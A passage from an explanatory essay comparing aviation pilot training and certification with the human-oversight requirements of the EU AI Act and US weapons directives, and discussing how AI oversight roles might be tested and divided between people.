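Many researchers would rather have engineers fix a confusing system than train people to adapt to it. Barshi recommends training in the logic of the automation only "in the absence of better design". He wants systems to show what state they are in, when they are about to change, and when something is preventing an expected change. That last indication would have helped the captain whose aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet because his own action had cancelled the levelling off.

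Mauro and colleagues reply that engineers cannot make the automation much simpler, because it has to fly through changing weather and traffic with little help from the pilot. But they think better displays could make the pilot's job easier. The new MD-11 display supports both points, because it left all 289 rules in place and changed only the words the pilots saw. Rushby's repairs to a simplified autopilot changed the rules themselves, so a pilot had less to remember.

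Redesign has its own drawbacks. Several pilots in the MD-11 experiment were uncomfortable because the new display no longer showed whether the nose or the engines were controlling the speed. Feary and colleagues also had to run an extra wire to the simulator's display unit, because the flight management computer did not normally send it the necessary data. Modifying every aircraft in service would be much more expensive than a two-hour lesson, and pilots would have to supervise the old design until the work was finished and then learn the new one.

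AI developers can change a display overnight, so they have less excuse for leaving the system's state hidden. If a product silently switches to a weaker model, an on-screen notice will help users more than a course explaining that products sometimes do this. But developers can't tell the overseer which answers are wrong, because they don't know either.

### A licence and a type rating

Aviation regulators require pilots to prove both that they can fly and that they understand the particular aircraft. A pilot's licence shows that the holder can fly, navigate and follow the rules of the air. In the United States, the captain of any jet or large aircraft also needs a type rating, which covers one model or a family of closely related ones. To earn it, the pilot has to answer questions about the aircraft's systems and pass a practical test in the aircraft or a simulator. Barshi, for example, has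 one airline transport licence and separate ratings for the Airbus A320, the Airbus A330, the Boeing 737 and a family of Cessna business jets. He would need another rating to captain a Boeing 777.

This is the clearest precedent for treating knowledge of the machine as a separate qualification, but the 737-300 study showed that a rating does not guarantee deep understanding. Pilots can pass a test made up mainly of standard manoeuvres by operating the automation correctly, and they seldom have to predict what it will do in an unusual situation.

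Regulators also have to decide when two aircraft differ enough to need separate training. The 737 MAX shared a type rating with the previous generation of 737s, so pilots could move to it after a short computer course, which did not mention MCAS. They could therefore be qualified to fly the MAX without knowing about the system. After the two crashes, the FAA required simulator training that covered it.

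Leadens (2020), in *Pilot Perception Of Automation Use*, cites a 2013 FAA study that found pilots lacked the in-depth knowledge and skill to control an aircraft's path properly. The study attributed this partly to training methods and training time, which might not be enough for pilots to master advanced automation. In Leadens's own survey, younger pilots trusted automation more than older ones and felt more confident using it, though this does not mean they understood it better.

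The FAA's 2022 advisory circular *Flightpath Management* addresses this weakness by treating flying by hand, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of a single job, controlling the aircraft's path, speed and height. It recommends that airlines train pilots in all three. A pilot therefore has to keep up both types of knowledge after earning the licence and the rating. The circular is advice, however, and airlines may meet the binding rules in other ways.

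### What the AI rules ask for

No AI regulation yet has an equivalent of the type rating. The closest is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As Gaube and colleagues explain, it requires human oversight to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. It also requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

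Article 14 requires overseers to be able, as far as is appropriate to the case, to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Most of this depends on understanding the particular system. The article does not require overseers to be able to do the system's task, although some could hardly interpret its output without that ability.

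Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in the work. The article does not define competence, so a hospital could appoint either a radiologist who knows little about the software or a technician who knows it well but cannot read a scan, and argue that it had complied. The hospital would have to justify its choice by what the oversight work involved.

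Neither article applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices.

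Article 4 concerns AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers to do what they could to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate, taking account of what the staff already knew and where they would use the AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with one for the EU and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Neither version requires anyone to show that they can predict a particular system's failures. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, general AI literacy did not help people judge their own performance.

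The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must also train them to understand how a weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and where its limits are, under realistic conditions that include an enemy trying to defeat it. The directive thus requires system-specific understanding, and because those who use the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, it also requires domain competence. It requires both more clearly than the AI Act does, but leaves the content of the training to the services. Hawley's criticism of Patriot crews, who had mainly learned drills, shows why that content matters.

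| Rule | System-specific understanding | Domain competence | Test of the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's licence and type rating | Required for each aircraft type | Required | Examination and practical test |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design must make it possible | Not named, but some outputs require it | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Possibly part of "competence" | Possibly part of "competence" | None specified |
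| AI Act, Article 4, as adopted in 2024 | General AI literacy, suited to the context | Taken into account but not required | None specified |
| Directive 3000.09 | Required through training | Required in the law of war and rules of engagement | Left to the armed services |

Gaube and colleagues warn that it is hard to test whether human oversight meets legal requirements, because the requirements are hard to turn into something measurable. An inspector can easily check that a company has appointed an overseer, given that person a course and installed a stop button, but these checks don't show that the overseer would notice a mistake.

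The two types of knowledge can be tested separately, at least for systems that judge one case at a time. To test domain competence, an examiner could give the overseer cases without the AI's answers and compare the overseer's answers with those of established experts. To test system-specific understanding, the examiner could describe a new set of cases and ask which ones the AI would probably get wrong, then run the system and count the correct predictions. An overseer who had only memorised the manual would do badly if it left out the system's real weaknesses. The test would need to be repeated after a major update to the system.

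Such an examination would still not measure attention. To do that, the organisation would have to plant errors in ordinary work and record how many the overseer caught, without letting any reach a patient or customer.

### Dividing the job

Few people have both deep knowledge of a subject and a good understanding of the AI system that works on it, so an organisation may find it easier to appoint two people than to train one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is correct, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect an AI system's failures.

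In one study, twelve people with experience of marking students' work in computer science or psychology were asked to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers. They worked in groups of three and had twenty minutes, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. They were told to check whether the system was marking correctly. Most of them began re-marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the familiar layout of the answers for a return to "old habits of grading exams".

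Some then thought of better methods, such as looking for the AI's strengths and weaknesses, or checking only unusual answers and those with full marks or none. Others concentrated on students who had narrowly failed, because an error there would do the most harm. They knew from marking which mistakes mattered, but had no information about which ones this system tended to make. One participant said this had made it hard to concentrate on overseeing the system instead of marking.

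Faas and colleagues studied how people approached the work but did not report how many of the AI's errors each method caught. The participants had never used AI for marking and had only one short session with it, so they might have abandoned their old habits with more practice. The workshops are good evidence that domain experts do not automatically know how to supervise, but no trained oversight staff took part for comparison.

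One group designed a screen that separated finding errors from correcting them, because they expected that an overseer who could change a mark would soon be marking everything again. The separation could also let different people do the two jobs.

Gaube and colleagues set out a more detailed division for a company that uses AI to score recorded job interviews. The software transcribes the applicant's speech and then rates the applicant. It makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, and even more when the applicant's first language is not English, so a good candidate may get a low score.

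| Overseer | What this person knows | What this person watches | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | How to assess applicants | Sound quality and transcription errors in each interview | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | How the system normally performs | Changes in scores across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the software |
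| Compliance officer | How to recognise unfair treatment | Problems the others report | Stop the software and propose a remedy |

The hiring manager might see three poor transcripts in a month and consider each bad luck. The technician, who sees hundreds, could recognise a pattern without knowing whether any of those applicants deserved the job. If they told each other what they had seen, they could discover that the software is rejecting suitable people because of their accents.

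That condition is the main drawback of dividing the work. If the technician notices 80% of such patterns, reports 80% of those, and the manager acts on 80% of the reports, the company corrects only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even though each person is fairly reliable. Reports also take time. A company can wait a day before rejecting an applicant, but an air traffic controller who doubts a collision warning cannot wait for a technician's opinion. When a decision must be made that quickly, one person needs enough of both types of knowledge to act alone, and colleagues can help only beforehand or afterwards.

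Sharing the work can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring example, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They recommend defining more clearly who is responsible for what. They identify a similar risk between air traffic controllers and their supervisors. A second overseer also may not provide an independent check, because automation bias affects teams too. If the hiring manager assumes that the technician would have stopped a faulty system, the manager has another reason to trust the score when no warning comes.

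Gaube and colleagues tried their scheme on paper in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that it revealed gaps in responsibility that people might have missed. Neither they nor Faas and colleagues compared a divided team with a single well-trained overseer. A fair comparison would give both the same total working time, since two people may catch more errors than one only because they work twice as many hours.
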